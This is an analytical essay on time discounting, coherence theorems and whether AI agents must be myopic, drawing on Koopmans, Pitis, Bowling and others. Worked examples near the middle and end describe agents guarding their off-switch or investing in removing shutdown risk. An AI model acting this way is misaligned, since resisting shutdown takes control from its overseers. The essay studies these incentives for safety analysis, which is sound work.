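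An agent that violates sensitivity, which requires that the first period can matter, also loses nothing by its own standard over finitely many trades. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and ranks reward streams by their average. It is indifferent to giving a trader one step's reward or a million steps' worth, because neither changes the average. But if it gives away its reward at every step forever, its average falls from 1 to 0. It can avoid this by comparing "always give" with "never give" before it starts.

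Even the ordinary coherence argument falls short for continuity. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains full arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity over lotteries. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and pay the same penny when the risk is one in a billion. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation" because the agent gets something for its money, however little. Similarly, the patient agent that gives up a unit of reward now for a tiny permanent gain makes a trade that may look absurd to others but isn't a sure loss.

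Boundedness, the requirement that there be a best stream and a worst stream, is harder to dismiss. Without a best stream, an agent may have no best plan, and the strongest case for discounting starts from this problem.

Monotonicity has the most direct support of the conditions in these theorems, because an agent that violates it may choose a stream that is worse in every period. But monotonicity does not require an agent to discount, since the undiscounted overtaking criterion also satisfies it.

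### Stationarity and changes of mind

Writers on discounting often defend stationarity by pointing out that people who violate it reverse their preferences as time passes. That runs together three properties, which Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates:

- *Stationarity*: today's ranking of two dated rewards stays the same if both move later by the same amount.
- *Time consistency*, or dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two rewards on fixed dates the same way today and later.
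- *Time invariance*: the agent's preferences depend only on how far away rewards are, not on the calendar date.

Any two of these imply the third. An agent can therefore violate stationarity and remain consistent if it also gives up time invariance.

*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) applies this to groups. Suppose a group has two members, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and gives each future step the average of its members' weights. The next step gets a weight of 0.7 and the one after that 0.53. The ratio between neighbouring weights rises from 0.7 at first to about 0.9 after ten steps, so the group violates stationarity. The group will revise its plans if it restarts this calculation every day, but not if it assigns the weights to calendar dates once and keeps them.

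Halevy also tested whether people have some of these properties without the others. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and a payment one week later that ranged from $99 to $110, and made similar choices at a tenth of the stakes. In one set of choices the earlier payment was immediate, and in another it was four weeks away. After four weeks they chose again. More than half of the 117 students in the main analysis were consistent over time, but only about three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences. For example, an agent whose discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5 has stationary preferences on each day but still abandons its plans.

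An agent can violate time invariance even if its basic tastes stay the same, as the philosopher Schwarz shows in *Time consistency and stationarity*. Someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not on consecutive days, may want wine today but not on day 10, because they expect to have some on day 9. When day 10 comes, they still don't want it. Their taste hasn't changed and they have kept to their plan, but they violate both stationarity and time invariance.

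A trader can exploit an agent that discounts hyperbolically and measures every delay from the present. Such an agent may prefer 10 now to 15 a day later, but prefer the 15 when both are ten days further away. If it values a reward of A after D days at A/(1+D), then 10 on day 10 is worth 10/11 to it today, or 0.91, and 15 on day 11 is worth 15/12, or 1.25. An agent that owns a claim to the 10 will therefore pay, say, 0.2 today to exchange it for the 15. On day 10, the 15 is still a day away and worth 7.5, so the agent will pay another 1 to exchange it for 10 immediately. It ends up with the same 10 it would have received without trading, but has paid 1.2.

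Foresight stops this scheme, since an agent that expects to switch back will not pay for the first exchange. But the trader can use a different one. Suppose the agent owns the 15 due on day 11, and the trader announces today that they will offer 9 for it on day 10. The agent knows that it will accept, because 9 at once will then beat 7.5. Today, however, it values the 9 at only 0.82 and the 15 at 1.25. It will therefore pay up to 0.43 today for the trader to withdraw the offer, just to keep what it already owns. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a similar scheme, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays at the start because it foresees all the later trades.

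An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.5 makes the same choices differently. Today it prefers the 10, because it values the 15 at only 7.5. For days 10 and 11 the values shrink to about 0.0098 and 0.0073, but it still prefers the 10, and it will still prefer it when day 10 comes. An agent that adds up rewards over a fixed number of days without discounting prefers the 15 every time. The trader can't charge either agent for switching, even though the first has an effective horizon of only two days. Over a fixed period, the trader couldn't charge an agent with a discount factor of 1.1 either, although it gives later rewards more weight.

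The pressure to avoid preference reversals therefore favours a constant discount rate, but it doesn't favour a positive rate. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz found that an agent that discounts by delay keeps to its plans only if the rate is constant. That result first gave exponential discounting its reputation as rational.

Even this pressure may be slight. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* considers someone who discounts by 5% at every step except one, where they discount by 4.99%. In principle a trader could exploit the difference, but they would first have to find it, and it is worth about 0.01 on a reward of 100.

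Defenders of coherence arguments often reply that the arguments don't depend on traders, because inconsistency also leads to worse results in ordinary choices. *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes this precise for a world without chance, in which an agent cares only about the state of the world at a fixed final time. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. It then ends in whichever state it started in, although it could have reached any other. This policy can be optimal only if the agent values all final states equally. More generally, a policy whose choices conflict in this way across all final states can't be optimal for an agent that prefers some final states to others.

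Discounting does not affect this theorem, because a discount factor γ multiplies the value of every state at the final time T by γ^T, which leaves their order unchanged. The post also concludes that if an incoherent system can be described as maximising anything, its goals must be mostly short-range, whereas coherence places real limits on agents whose long-range goals dominate. The theorem covers only a very simple world, but this conclusion runs against the argument for myopia because it links coherence to concern for distant results.

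### When to stop waiting

A better case for discounting starts from a problem with no natural end. Suppose an agent with no deadline can stop at any step, and stopping at step n gives a reward of n. If the agent doesn't discount, it always does better by waiting one more step. Even without a trader to trick it, an agent that follows this reasoning every time never stops and gets nothing, which is worse than stopping at step 1.

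Foresight helps only in part. An agent that compares whole plans will see that waiting forever yields nothing, so it can decide to stop at, say, step 1,000 and do well. But stopping one step later would always be better, so the agent has no best plan.

A discount factor of 0.99 solves the problem. At step n, the agent compares n now with 0.99 × (n+1) for waiting one step. Waiting is better while n is below 99, and the two options are equal at n = 99. The agent therefore stops at step 99 or 100, and either is worth about 36.6 when discounted to the start. The solution is also stable, because the agent makes the same comparison when it reaches those steps.

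In this case, discounting does give the agent something it lacked, although the problem wasn't incoherence. On the coherence literature's own terms, this is the best reason to expect a positive discount rate. It is still a weak reason to expect myopia, because any discount factor below 1 is enough. With γ = 0.999999, for example, the agent waits until step 999,999 or 1,000,000.

Other remedies don't involve discounting. If the agent faces a deadline, it stops at the deadline. If its utility reaches a maximum at a payment of 1,000, it has no reason to continue past step 1,000. If its utility approaches a ceiling without reaching it, as n/(n+1) does, there is still no best step at which to stop, but an agent that stops at step 1,000 is within 0.001 of the most it could get. Bales considers only finite sequences of decisions, on the grounds that these are the appropriate ones for modelling advanced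 AI, and the problem doesn't arise in a finite sequence.

An agent that discounts can also wait forever. If the payment grows by 2% a step and γ = 0.99, each step of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098, so the agent always does better by waiting longer. Guaranteeing a best time to stop requires both a discount factor below 1 and some limit on how fast utility can grow.

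### Comparing endless games

The immortal go player from the LessWrong exchange faces a simpler version of the problem if we leave out lessons. He gains 1 for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time, so he earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per hour. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time, so he earns 0.2 per game, or 0.6 per hour.

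Both totals are infinite over an endless future, but the average reward standard ranks fast play higher without discounting, because fast play yields 0.6 per hour and the alternative yields 0.4. The commenter who devised the example accepted that the standard works here and added the lessons to make the problem harder.

A serious weakness of average reward, however, is that it ignores any finite loss. The go player could play slowly for a thousand years before switching to fast play. He would lose about 1.75 million points, but his long-run average would still be 0.6 per hour, so by this standard he would be indifferent to the loss, just as he would be to giving all those points to a stranger.

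He can correct this without discounting by using the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals. Fast play from the start is ahead after the first hour and stays ahead, so he will not waste the thousand years. But neither standard helps the agent that must decide when to stop waiting. Stopping at any time and never stopping all give a long-run average of zero, so average reward ranks them equally. Under the overtaking criterion, waiting one more step is always better.

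## Do the theorems cover agents that choose policies under uncertainty?

Koopmans's axioms cover only streams of outcomes that are known with certainty, so one might object that the impatience theorems don't apply to an agent that has to choose a policy under uncertainty.

An agent's ranking of certain streams doesn't determine how it ranks policies with uncertain outcomes. Suppose two agents both rank certain streams by their discounted sum V, but one judges a policy by the average of V and the other by the average of √V. One policy leads to a stream with V = 50 for sure, and another leads with equal chances to a stream with V = 0 or V = 110. The first agent takes the gamble, because the gamble's average V is 55. The second takes the sure thing, because √50 is about 7.1 and half of √110 is about 5.2.

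Two facts weaken this objection. When a policy's results involve no chance, choosing the policy amounts to choosing a known stream of outcomes, so an agent that satisfies Koopmans's axioms in those cases must discount in them. Economists also extended the theorems to uncertain streams decades ago.

### Adding uncertainty to Koopmans's axioms

R. F. Meyer published one such extension in 1976. Epstein, who also helped devise the utility function with a varying discount factor described earlier, published another in *Stationary cardinal utility and optimal growth under uncertainty* (1983). As Kochov (2015) explains in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, Epstein combined expected utility with a version of stationarity for uncertain streams. The agent then values a stream that starts with outcome x at

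u(x) + b(x) × (expected value of everything after x)

Here b(x) is a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, which may depend on x.

This form follows from applying stationarity to gambles. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a future worth 50 for sure and an even chance of futures worth 0 and 100. By stationarity, it must stay indifferent when x comes before each of these futures. So the formula that turns the value of a future into the value of "x, then that future" must send 50 to the midpoint of the values it gives for 0 and 100. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, so the formula must be a straight line, with intercept u(x) and slope b(x). Without uncertainty, Koopmans's recursion also allowed many curved formulas, so stationarity is more restrictive under uncertainty. Kochov shows that the formula must be a straight line even if the agent doesn't maximise expected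 utility, for example if it holds several probability estimates and judges each stream by the worst of them.

Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, derive a single constant discount factor from a stronger axiom, which lets the inserted outcome be uncertain and come at any date. Their example shows how demanding this axiom is. A firm must invest in either solar or carbon technology before an election. Next year the winner will pay a subsidy of 10, to solar firms if the Democrats win and to carbon firms if the Republicans win. The firm thinks both results are equally likely and is indifferent between the technologies. Then the government postpones the subsidy by a year, and the Republicans promise every firm a tax cut worth 7 in the meantime if they win. Solar now brings in 10 if the Democrats win and 7 if the Republicans win, while carbon brings in nothing or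 17. A cautious manager would choose solar, but the axiom requires the firm to remain indifferent. Bastianello and Faro also prove a version of the theorem that exempts hedges like this one, which allows for caution about uncertainty and still gives a constant discount factor below 1.

The impatience results still hold when streams are uncertain, but the impatience comes from a continuity assumption, not from the uncertainty. Kochov, like Bastianello and Faro, assumes a form of continuity that already builds in neglect of remote events, as the distance measure with halving weights does.

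Other assumptions about risk can even remove discounting. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Preferences over Time*, the chapter that contains Meyer's work, say that the appropriate model depends greatly on when the uncertainty resolves and how long the horizon is. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, assumes a finite horizon and an agent that doesn't care when it learns information it can't act on. The agent also dislikes risk for its own sake, apart from any wish for smooth consumption, and ranks gambles the same way if all of them are postponed. Traeger proves that these conditions together rule out pure time preference.

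The reason is that discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles, and smaller stakes call for less caution. Suppose an agent adds up its discounted utility to a total T and maximises the average of −e^(−T). It values an even chance of 0 or 2 units now as much as a sure 0.57 or so, and therefore prefers a sure 0.65. If both options are delayed by one step and γ = 0.5, the sure option is worth 0.325. The gamble becomes an even chance of 0 or 1, which the agent values at about 0.38, so it now prefers the gamble. With γ = 1, the delay changes nothing. The standard discounted model avoids this conflict because it leaves out intrinsic aversion to risk. Traeger's agent does give less weight to expected future utility when uncertainty grows with time, but that weight would be higher in an agent that could predict better.

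### Ranking a situation and a policy together

An AI agent also acts along the way, so its task is still not quite a choice among uncertain streams. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts by asking what such an agent should have preferences about.

Pitis defines preferences over *prospects*. A prospect is a pair (s, Π) of a state s and a policy Π that the agent follows from there, so all the uncertainty is still ahead. Trajectories, which are full records of states and actions, are harder to judge. If a driver speeds through fog and arrives safely, it is unclear whether to judge that trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. Policies on their own are also hard to compare, because which one is better may depend on the state the agent is in.

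Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the date or on the agent's history. If the past matters, a designer can add the relevant part of it to the description of the state. An agent never chooses between prospects that start in different states, so Pitis imagines a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", somewhat like a designer's choice of the agent's initial internal state.

The first four axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, applied to lotteries over prospects. Pitis uses asymmetry and negative transitivity in place of completeness and transitivity, and keeps independence and continuity. The other three concern action over time:

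- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce exactly the same process from state s, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers "take action a, then follow Π" to "take action a, then follow Ω" exactly when it prefers Π to Ω after taking a, before it sees the result.
- Horizon continuity: the value of following Π for n steps and then switching to Ω approaches the value of following Π forever as n grows.

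From these axioms Pitis derives a recursion for the utility U of taking action a in state s and following Π afterward:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

E stands for the average over the possible next states s′. The proof compares the agent's scale of value before the action with its scale afterward. Dynamic consistency makes the two scales rank all later plans, and lotteries over them, the same way. By the expected utility theorem, such scales can differ only in their zero point and unit. R(s, a) is the shift in the zero point, and Γ(s, a) is the ratio of the units.

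The ratio has to be positive, or the ranking would reverse. But the first six axioms don't require it to be below 1 or the same for every state and action. Koopmans could relate the units of different periods because his stationarity axiom applied to one stream shifted by a step, but Pitis's dynamic consistency axiom only relates plans that share the same state and first action.

Horizon continuity then restores discounting in the long run. The value of following Π for n steps and then Ω differs from the value of following Π forever only because of what happens after step n. Horizon continuity requires this difference to vanish as n grows. Since the recursion multiplies the difference by Γ at every step, the product of the Γs must shrink toward zero on average. Individual factors can still exceed 1. For example, if an agent alternates between two states with factors of 1.2 and 0.5, each round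 trip multiplies the weight of the future by 0.6.

Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild version of impatience, so the theorem gets long-run discounting by assuming a form of impatience. An agent that ranks policies by average reward violates the axiom. If Π earns 1 per step and Ω earns nothing, then following Π for any finite number of steps, even a trillion, and Ω from then on gives an average of 0, but following Π forever gives an average of 1. As with the other continuity axioms, the threat of exploitation gives such an agent little reason to change.

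### Preferences that fit no fixed discount factor

Pitis's Cliff Example shows why one might want Γ to vary. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its utility is 100 for staying on the low path forever, 50 for the high path and 0 for the middle one. It also has preferences among the routes down. The table compares its utilities with those that follow from a fixed γ of 0.9, if each reward depends only on the current path and action.

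| What the agent does | Its utility | Utility with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Starts in the middle and jumps down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Stays in the middle for one step, then jumps | 70 | 70 |
| Starts high and makes both jumps at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stays high for one step, then makes both jumps | 60 | 60 |
| Stays in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| Stays high forever | 50 | −30 |

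The first five rows determine the rewards. One step in the middle followed by a jump is worth 70, and an immediate jump is worth 80, so the reward for a step in the middle must be 70 − 0.9 × 80, or −2. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 0.9 × 70, or −3. Repeating these steps forever is worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which is the wrong order. No other γ below 1 fixes this, because the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more.

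Letting the discount factor vary solves the problem. Pitis sets Γ at 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 for everything else. Staying high forever, with a reward of 25 per step, is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as required, and staying in the middle, with a reward of zero, is worth 0.

These preferences don't look irrational, and they satisfy all seven axioms. An agent may therefore not have a single discount factor or a well-defined effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The Cliff agent looks much less far ahead while it is on the high path than after it leaves.

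### Why some factors can exceed one

Meyer and Epstein derive nearly the same recursion as Pitis but conclude that no factor can be greater than 1. They assume that every trajectory, including arbitrary ones, has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. They use the proof that excluded γ above 1 for Koopmans, repeatedly adding the same state and action to the start of a trajectory.

According to Pitis, the argument fails for an agent choosing policies because the repeated trajectory may be impossible. In chess, for example, a player can't move the same pawn to e4 on every turn, so an agent has no reason to have a preference about such a game. The repeated trajectory is also impossible for the agent that moves between two states. Its factor of 1.2 applies only when it leaves the first state, and it must pass through the second before it can leave the first again. Every trajectory it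 can follow has a bounded value.

Pitis also gives a case in which the repetition is possible but never lasts. Suppose the walker on the high path now slips to the middle path half the time, and Γ for trying to stay high is 1.2. If it jumps to the low path as soon as it slips, the utility U of trying to stay high satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. A walker that never slipped would collect an infinite weighted total. But the chance of staying up for n steps is 0.5ⁿ and the weight on the nth step is 1.2ⁿ, so together they shrink by a factor of 0.6 per step.

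The disagreement is about which comparisons a rational agent must be able to make. Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired Koopmans's theorem by no longer requiring the agent to rank every conceivable stream, and Pitis's reply takes a similar approach. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that only needs preferences about things that could happen. Such an agent still discounts in the long run if it satisfies horizon continuity, so this part of Pitis's argument changes the form of the impatience result but doesn't overturn it.

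### The same behaviour with any discount factor

Another of Pitis's theorems does more damage to the inference from γ to myopia. Take an agent that satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy, and let U* be its utility under that policy. Now pick any fixed γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and define a new reward:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

The agent's old optimal policy is also optimal for this reward and this γ. The definition subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the reward, and the discounted sum adds it back, so every action keeps its old value.

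For example, a system's operators might be able to shut it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. While on, the system can work, which earns 1 per step but carries a 10% chance of shutdown before the next step, or guard the switch, which earns 0.5 per step and guarantees that it stays on. With γ = 0.99, guarding forever is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50. Working for one step and guarding after that is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 50 = 45.55, so the system guards the switch. With γ = 0, it would work, because 1 is more than 0.5.

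Pitis's formula gives other pairs of rewards and discount factors with the same best policy:

| γ | Reward for guarding | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 23.05 |
| 0 | 50 | 45.55 |

The agent in the last row has an effective horizon of one step, the shortest possible. It still gives up productive work at every step to avoid being shut down, because the reward for each action already accounts for that action's long-run consequences. Someone other than the agent can work out those consequences, such as an overseer who scores each action by how well things are likely to turn out years later.

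Changing the rewards can also make a system with γ = 0.99 behave myopically. If it gets 0.109 for working and −0.49 for guarding, its best policy is to work and ignore the risk of shutdown, as it was for the agent with γ = 0 under the original rewards. So we can't tell from γ alone whether an agent's behaviour is myopic. We also need to know what the rewards measure.

This equivalence covers only the best policy in one particular environment, and the agents behave differently in others. If the operators promise never to switch the system off while it works, the agent with γ = 0.99 and the original rewards goes back to work, which is now worth 100, but the agent with γ = 0 keeps guarding until someone recalculates its rewards.

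The agents also disagree about inferior policies. The original agent values always working at about 9.2, but the agent with γ = 0 values it at 45.55, because its reward is calculated as if it will guard the switch from the next step on. Both agents assign a value of 25 to a gamble with an even chance of starting switched off or of starting on and guarding forever. The original agent therefore prefers the gamble to always working, while the agent with γ = 0 prefers always working. An observer could tell the agents apart by asking them about enough hypothetical choices, but not by watching them act optimally in a single environment.

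### What a reward function requires

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences fit it. They start with preferences over lotteries of finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and add one axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

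Under the axiom, putting a step t before each of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number γ(t). Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent will live through a wonderful history or a dull one, and the step t must come before one of the two. If γ(t) is 1, the agent doesn't care which history the step delays, even though it much prefers the wonderful one. If γ(t) is lower, the agent would rather delay the dull one.

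Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when each step t has a reward r(t) that depends only on that step, such that the utility of "t, then h" is r(t) plus γ(t) times the utility of h. The axiom itself restricts γ(t) to values from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues show that γ(t) can also be above 1 if one requires only that a shared first step never reverse a preference, a condition much closer to Koopmans's stationarity.

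An agent with γ = 1 at every step, the upper end of the range, satisfies all five axioms, so the axioms don't imply myopia. Such an agent can be perfectly patient because every history is finite, and so is every total. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues in effect apply the overtaking criterion to expected totals. That criterion can't rank every pair of policies, even for an agent with complete preferences over everything that might happen in a finite time.

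If rewards may depend on the whole history, even the fifth axiom is unnecessary. We can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, and add these rewards up without discounting. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.5 and receives 1 per step can then be described as an undiscounted agent with the same preferences that receives 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. A discount factor below 1 therefore describes something definite about an agent only once we have fixed what its rewards may depend on.

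### Combining patient and impatient objectives

AI systems often serve several people or pursue several objectives, and these may have different discount factors. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of an agent that values both play and work. Play earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two discounted sums, working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working is worth 3.20, and playing twice and then working is worth 3.18. So it decides to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow it repeats the calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

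Pitis proves that objectives with different discount factors can't be combined using constant weights if the combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be dynamically consistent, and be indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent. These conditions would require the combined discount factor to equal each objective's discount factor, which is impossible when those factors differ.

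The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and working straight away is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective.

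The weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, so after ten steps it is about 357 times as large as at the start. An agent that combines objectives consistently therefore acts more and more on the most patient of them. Pitis notes that the theorem does not determine the combined discount factor γ, and suggests that one could set it to the highest individual factor, here 0.9. A value of 1 would also fit, with all the discounting coming from the history-dependent weights.

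Pitis doesn't think agents should always be this consistent, because that would bind them forever to the weights their first users chose. Pitis instead proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of earlier weights fades and current preferences replace them. If the fade is slow enough, the agent in the example still plays once and then works. This approach gives up a little dynamic consistency so that later users also have a say.

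## Does a finite future free agents from the theorems?

The proof that ruled out γ = 1 works only for streams that never end. It relies on the fact that adding another a to the front of the endless stream a, a, a, … gives the same stream. If there is a last period, adding an a makes the stream one step longer. An agent that adds up rewards values N steps of a at N × u(a) and N + 1 steps at (N + 1) × u(a), so no contradiction follows.

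An agent that faces a fixed number of periods, N, can be patient by adding up its rewards without discounting. Every stream has a finite total, so the agent can compare any two. If no reward changes by more than d, the total changes by at most N × d, so the ranking is continuous. Raising the reward in any period raises the total, and by the same amount in the last period as in the first. Diamond showed that no ranking of endless streams can combine these properties.

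### What replaces stationarity

Under Koopmans's stationarity axiom, adding the same first outcome to two streams doesn't change which one an agent prefers. If the agent's life lasts exactly N steps, the extra outcome fits only if the last one is dropped. Suppose an agent with three steps prefers the rewards 1, 1, 5 to 1, 1, 0. Adding a 1 to the front of each and dropping the last reward turns both into 1, 1, 1, so the agent no longer prefers either. Any agent that cares about its last period would violate this form of stationarity, whether or not it discounts.

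Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, avoids this by moving the shared outcome from the front to the end. If the agent prefers (a, x₂, …, xₙ) to (a, y₂, …, yₙ), it must prefer (x₂, …, xₙ, a) to (y₂, …, yₙ, a). Together with some standard axioms, this makes each period's weight a constant δ times the previous period's. But the proof shows only that δ is positive. To get δ below 1, Anchugina adds a separate impatience axiom, which requires the agent to prefer having the better of two outcomes first, whereas Koopmans derived impatience from other conditions.

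Peitler (2023), in *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons*, considers an agent with a finite life, which chooses among shorter and shorter streams of outcomes as it ages. Two conditions connect these choices. *Constancy* requires that a choice about the next few steps depend neither on the past nor on how many unaffected steps follow. *Consistency* requires the agent to rank its remaining plans the same way before and after it receives an outcome. If the agent lives for at least three periods and cares about the order of outcomes, these conditions give it a constant discount factor, which can be any positive number except 1, so it may give later rewards more weight than earlier ones. If it doesn't care about order, it must either add up the utilities of its outcomes without discounting or multiply them together. A perfectly patient agent can thus satisfy both conditions.

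The last period must be a fixed date, though. Suppose an agent always adds up its rewards over the current step and the next nine. At step 0 it owns a claim to 5 units at step 12, which is outside its window, so it will give up a little reward to exchange the claim for 1 unit at step 9. At step 3 its window reaches step 12, and it will give up a little more to reverse the exchange. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that a sliding horizon of fixed length makes plans inconsistent in this way, while a fixed lifetime does not. An agent with a fixed lifetime looks exactly as far ahead as it has left to live, so it will wait almost a million steps for a slightly larger reward when it has a million left, but has no use for a six-step plan when it has five left.

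### Tasks that end

Reinforcement learning often uses undiscounted sums for tasks that end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that developers commonly set γ to 1, which is mathematically sound because each episode has a finite length. An episode here is one response, and the model often receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. With γ = 1, that reward counts the same however long the response is. If γ were 0.999 per token (a word or piece of a word), a reward of 1 would be worth about 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000.

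Some researchers use this effect deliberately. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment using a small language model, Qwen3 1.7B, and a set of school mathematics problems. Lower values of γ reliably shortened the model's responses but could reduce its accuracy. Discounting here serves to save tokens, and developers can leave γ at 1 without violating any axiom that makes sense for the task. Even Pitis's seven axioms, including horizon continuity, allow γ = 1 for tasks that end.

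### When the agent doesn't know when it will end

A deployed agent may not know in advance which period will be its last. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, consider a society that ends at a random time and adds up its utility without discounting until then. We can find the expected total by averaging the totals for each possible lifetime, weighted by probability. We can also add up the utility at each step t, weighted by the probability that the society lasts that long, because that utility counts only if the society still exists then.

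If the *hazard rate* h, the chance that the agent comes to an end in each step, is constant, the probability that it survives t steps is (1−h)^t. An agent with a discount factor of 1−h gives the same weights to rewards t steps away. An undiscounting agent with a hazard rate of 1% therefore makes the same choices as an agent with γ = 0.99 and no risk of ending, as long as its actions don't affect h. But the undiscounting agent has no time preference, and gives later rewards less weight only because it may not be there to receive them.

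The two agents behave differently once they can reduce the danger. At a reward of 1 per step, the undiscounting agent expects a total of 1/h, so cutting h from 1% to 0.1% raises its expected total from 100 to 1,000. It would give up all its reward for up to 229 steps to make that cut, even if it faced the old risk in the meantime. For an agent with a true discount factor of 0.99 in the same danger, the same cut raises the value of its future only from about 50 to 91, and it would give up no more than 29 steps of reward.

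This reverses the safety conclusion of the argument from impatience. A myopic agent has little reason to invest in its own survival, but an agent whose horizon is short only because it is in danger has a strong reason to remove the danger, including any risk of shutdown. If it succeeds, its effective horizon grows, and plans that were too long become worthwhile. Someone who saw only its earlier choices could easily mistake it for an impatient agent.

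The hazard may also depend on the agent's ordinary decisions. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent that stops collecting reward once its budget runs out, so its chance of survival depends on the actions it picks. As a simpler example, suppose a risky method earns 2 per step with a hazard rate of 5%, and a safe one earns 1 per step with a hazard rate of 1%. The risky method is worth 40 and the safe one 100, so the agent chooses the safe method even though it earns half as much per step.

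Whether an agent has an incentive to survive depends on how its rewards compare with the value it gives to ending. When the stream of rewards has a fixed length, subtracting 2 from every reward changes no preference. But if the agent can affect how long it lasts, and ending counts as zero, the subtraction can turn a gain of 1 per step into a loss of 1 per step, and the agent would then do best to end at once. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Changing only the scale on which AIXI receives its rewards can turn it from suicidal to self-preserving. Peitler's extension to lives of different lengths likewise gives utility a meaningful zero, so an extra period is worth having only if its utility is positive.

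An agent may also judge its life by reward per step instead of total reward. In the example, the expected total divided by the expected lifetime is 100/100 = 1 before the agent cuts the hazard and 1,000/1,000 = 1 afterwards, so the agent gains nothing from a longer life by this standard. Khan and Stinchcombe regard this as a serious defect in decisions about how long society will last, because dividing by the lifetime leaves out the benefit to everyone who would live in the added years. But a designer might welcome an AI system that is indifferent to how long it runs.

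### When the agent doesn't know the hazard rate

So far the agent has known h. Suppose instead that it thinks hazard rates of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. Its chance of reaching a given step is the average of the two survival probabilities, not the survival probability at the average hazard rate of 0.55%. The last column of the table shows how fast the averaged weight falls at each step.

| Step | Weight at a known hazard of 0.55% | Weight with even odds on 1% and 0.1% | Effective rate with even odds |
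|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.36% |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.10% |

Almost all of the 0.18 at step 1,000 comes from the lower hazard. If the true rate is 1%, the agent has almost no chance of reaching step 1,000, so the 1% rate hardly affects how it should plan for that step.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman used the same reasoning for interest rates. He argued that when future rates are uncertain, one should average the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls over time toward the lowest possible rate. Economists later disputed whether this is the right average for investments, since comparing investments by their value at a future date can give the opposite result. That dispute doesn't affect survival, because the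 agent's overall chance of surviving is the average of the survival probabilities.

If the agent considers a range of hazard rates, its weights can become hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) reproduces a result from Sozou (1998) for an agent whose beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k. This agent's chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt), the standard formula for hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a more general version, in which the denominator is raised to a power that depends on the agent's beliefs.

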